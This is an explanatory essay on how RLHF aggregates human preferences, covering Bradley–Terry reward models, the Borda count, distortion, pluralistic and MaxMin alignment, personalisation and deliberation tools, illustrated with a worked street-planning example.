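The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. People called raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers then train a second program, called a reward model, to give any answer a score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for answering too differently from how it did before.

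The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(x beats y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y))

Here r(x) is the score of answer x. If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to choose either one. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Developers look for the scores that make the raters' choices most likely.

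Suppose the council trains a chatbot to recommend a plan for the street, with the three residents as raters. Ana prefers A to C and C to B, while Ben and Chloe have the opposite order, so two of the three choose B over C, C over A, and B over A. The reward model's best-fitting scores are about 0.47 for B, 0 for C and −0.47 for A. The residents' ratings added up to 17 for A, 15 for C and 14 for B, so the reward model ranks the plans in the reverse order of their totals.

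The last step can magnify this result. In theory, the training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(kr), where r is the answer's score and k is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. If the chatbot recommended all three plans equally often at first, then with k = 1 it would recommend B 50% of the time and A 19%. With k = 5, it would recommend B 90% of the time and A less than 1%, even though a third of the residents rank A first.

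### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison, like a ranking, records which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Repeated choices can partly reflect strength if people are inconsistent, because someone who barely prefers B will sometimes pick A. If each resident's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, with the resident's own ratings as the scores, Ben and Chloe would pick B over A 88% of the time, and Ana would almost never do so. B would still win 59% of these choices, and the reward model would still rank B first and A last. Ana would already be choosing A almost every time, so having more at stake could barely change the result.

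Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this kind of training ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means the average rate at which raters prefer an answer to each alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score but has no information about what makes the raters differ, such as who they are. The result holds because, when the scores fit the ratings as well as possible, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted rate. In the street example, the model predicts that B beats C 62% of the time and beats A 72% of the time. Both figures are wrong, but they average 67%, which is B's actual average win rate.

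The Borda count gives the same order as average utility if raters differ from the average only by random noise that has the same distribution for every answer. This might be roughly true when raters misjudge which of two summaries is more accurate. The assumption fails when a minority has much more at stake than everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which saves most users a little time but may keep a poor student from going to college.

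More comparisons of the same kind would not solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that even with an unlimited number of them, no method can always recover the order of average utilities. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can lower average utility. They divide the best achievable average by the trained model's average, and call the largest possible ratio the method's distortion. Choosing B instead of A on the street gives a ratio of only 17/14, or 1.21. But if people are as consistent as the residents in the last example and each makes one comparison, every method has some population for which it achieves at most about a fifth of the best average. RLHF can do worse than this limit, especially when the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. These results describe worst cases, not what usually happens.

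Developers could ask for more than one comparison per person. Halpern and colleagues explain that with only one each, developers can't tell a population that doesn't care from one that splits evenly between two strong preferences. Under some conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how many of each. Developers could also ask for ratings. A model fitted to ratings by ordinary regression does learn the average, and would put plan A first, but the council would again have to ask whether Ana's points are worth as much as Ben's.

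Raters can also gain by lying under the Borda count. If Ana claims to prefer C to A, C ties with B, which she prefers to B winning outright. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive, especially random dictatorship, which follows the preference of one rater chosen at random. Nobody can gain by lying under that rule, but it would choose plan A for the street one time in three and plan B otherwise. The expected total is 15, the same as for choosing C.

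### Majorities, circles and unanimous raters

The Borda count and majority voting agree in the street example, but they can differ. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two of five people rank red first, green second and blue last, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red wins 7 of the individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF would favour red even though three of the five people like blue best. Favouring red may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the developers should know that they have made it.

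Developers can change the voting system that combines the ratings when they clean up noisy data. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the reward model, which then ranks answers by how many of these votes they win.

Majority preferences can also be circular, and no set of scores can represent a circle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the probability of a circle approaches 1 as the number of raters grows, if their preferences are of a general kind. Circles should be less common among raters who mostly agree. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), the source of the proof, examines an alternative called Nash learning, which uses no scores and looks for a model whose answers people would prefer at least half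 the time to those of any rival model. If preferences are circular, the model varies its answers. Gölz and colleagues show that this method achieves the lowest possible distortion in the worst case, but it would not help Ana. The preferences on her street are not circular, so Nash learning would choose B every time.

Reward models can fail even when all raters agree. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies models that score an answer by adding up weighted features, such as accuracy, length and tone. Halpern and colleagues report its proof that such a model can rank one answer below another even though every rater prefers the first. The model has to use the same weights for every comparison, and weights that get the unanimous one right may fit many others worse. A majority vote between the two answers would always rank the unanimous choice first. The proof shows that reward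 models can make this mistake, but not how often they do.

Near-copies can also change the winner. The architect deliberately changed the Borda winner by drawing extra versions of plan C, but a language model produces near-copies without anyone intending it, because it phrases the same answer in many ways. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues describe, give less weight to answers that are similar to many others. This solves the problem once someone has decided how to measure similarity. "Take the drug with food" and "Take the drug without food" are similar in wording, but a patient needs the reward model to treat them as different.

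### Who the evaluator is

The evaluators seem to be the raters, who are often a poor sample of the people who will use the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a model trained on the pooled choices of unrepresentative contractors does not follow society's preferences. The reward model must also extrapolate from a few people's ratings of a few answers to everyone else and all other answers. If Ana is too ill to take part, her judgments are not counted at all.

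The company training the model is also an evaluator, because it tells the raters what to look for. In one dataset from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. A rater could prefer clear lock-picking instructions under the first instruction and a refusal under the second. Whoever decides how many comparisons of each kind to collect also decides how much helpfulness to trade for safety.

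In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model rather than a person compares answers, using a written list of principles. Halpern and colleagues observe that such a list itself combines different people's principles, and that applying it takes discretion when two principles conflict. For example, if one principle favours honesty and another kindness, the grading model's choice of answer in effect determines what a frightened patient hears about her chances.

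All of these evaluators can judge an answer without seeing what happens afterward. Suppose a kidney patient asks a chatbot whether to switch to a gentler dialysis machine an hour further away. A rater can judge which of two answers is clearer or more sympathetic, but a patient who takes the advice will live with it for months. Experience-based ethics depends on how she feels during that time. The rater's choice is at best a prediction of this, and may only reflect his reaction to the text. The company could ask her three months later how her sessions felt. This would be slower and more expensive, but much closer to the evidence this kind of ethics requires.

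### Modelling the spread of opinion

Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for attempts to preserve disagreement in a model. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims. A chatbot with the first, Overton pluralism, would present the reasonable cases for A, B and C. One with the second, steerable pluralism, could argue from Ana's point of view when asked. One with the third, distributional pluralism, would recommend A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time. The paper adds that a developer must specify whose judgements define success, such as those of a country or a smaller group. All three aims are useful for a chatbot that advises many people, but the council can build only one plan.

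Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to expose disagreement by having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of just one. They tested this on Anthropic's dataset without including whether raters had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. One version of the method attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves when trained on only the helpfulness comparisons, 77% with only the harmlessness comparisons, and 53% with both. The lower figure for the combined data correctly indicated that a hidden factor was affecting the raters' choices.

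They then used the low end of each range as the score, so that an answer did well only if it was acceptable under both standards. The test used prompts that people had written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
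| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Nearly halving the failures is worth losing two points of helpfulness, although a second version of the method reduced them only to 20.3%. The experiment tested only the reward models, not a chatbot trained with them. Using the low end of the range is close to choosing the plan with the highest minimum rating. If the council applied this method to the residents' ratings, it would get plan C. Using the low end therefore replaces the Borda count with another moral choice, which is to protect whoever likes an answer least.

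### Protecting the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the highest-minimum rule to groups. They first tested how well a single reward model predicts a minority's choices, using two groups that preferred different kinds of answers. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 70.4% of one group's choices correctly. When the other group was ten times as large, that fell to 42%, worse than chance.

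One method sorts raters into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and repeatedly trains the language model to do better for whichever group currently has the lowest reward. In three tests, judged by the minority's standards, the resulting model's answers beat the original model's 56% to 60% of the time. A model trained on a single reward from data with a ten-to-one majority beat the original only 45% to 46% of the time. The majority did no worse under the new method. But the tests used only 50 questions, and GPT-4, a language model, simulated both groups of raters and judged the results. The experiment shows that the method can protect a minority with clear and consistent tastes, which real minorities may not have.

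*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) examines whether the protection still works when the minority contributes very little data, which leaves little to train its reward model on. The groups' scores are also hard to compare, because adding 5 to all of one group's Bradley–Terry scores would fit its choices just as well but could change which group seems worst off.

### A reward model for each person

Some developers fit the reward to each user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a system that learns a set of shared reward functions, then uses a few of a new user's choices to estimate how much weight that person gives to each. For example, a user who keeps picking short answers would soon get more of them.

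A single reward leaves room for improvement. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that an ordinary reward model predicted about 63% of individual choices in PRISM, a collection of conversations that people rated for themselves. A base model almost nine times as large barely changed this figure, perhaps because the model lacked information about the person. But researchers have little data on each person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) kept only PRISM users with at least six conversations, and the 1,287 people who remained had about six each.

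Personalisation avoids combining people's preferences when each person gets a separate answer. This works for choices such as the length of a summary, but not for decisions about a street, a vaccine policy or anything else that affects somebody besides the user. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

### Letting the public write the principles

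A company that trains its model on written principles can ask the public to help write them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They then trained a model on the rules that had broad support.

This makes the choice of values much more open than asking contractors to compare answers, and anyone can read the resulting list. But choosing rules with broad support also combines preferences, and it tends to leave out whatever matters greatly to only a few people. For example, a rule about wheelchair users might attract little interest from everyone else. The company still decides how to word and merge the proposals, and a model interprets the resulting rules in each conversation.

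### Drafting a statement the group can accept

People may also change their minds after hearing from each other, and a reward model fitted to their first reactions cannot account for this. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built to help small groups find a shared position and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

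Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show, with a voting rule that near-identical drafts can't distort. The members then rank the chosen drafts themselves, criticise the winner, and vote again on revised versions. The aggregation rule is explicit and gives everyone an equal vote, but it still uses only rankings.

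In 75 groups, one person with some training acted as mediator and was promised a bonus for writing popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so this is a modest benchmark.

Groups were less divided after using the machine. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the share of a group on one side of an issue and the share on the other, and it grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not move closer together. But people also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the convergence may be due more to the process of drafting and criticism than to the AI.

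Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but the statements suggest that the machine was not wearing dissenters down. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average. An analysis of the wording gave their views a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, written after the minority had criticised the first.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 British people in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no expert evidence, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief can end up agreeing on it. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships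 in democratic debate, whereas people who write privately to a machine never have to face those they disagree with.

On the street, the machine might draft a statement that all three residents could sign, such as that the council should choose a plan that lets Ana get outside without making Ben's and Chloe's days much worse. If Ben hadn't known that Ana was housebound, learning it might lead him to support plan A, though he would still rate his own days under it at 4.
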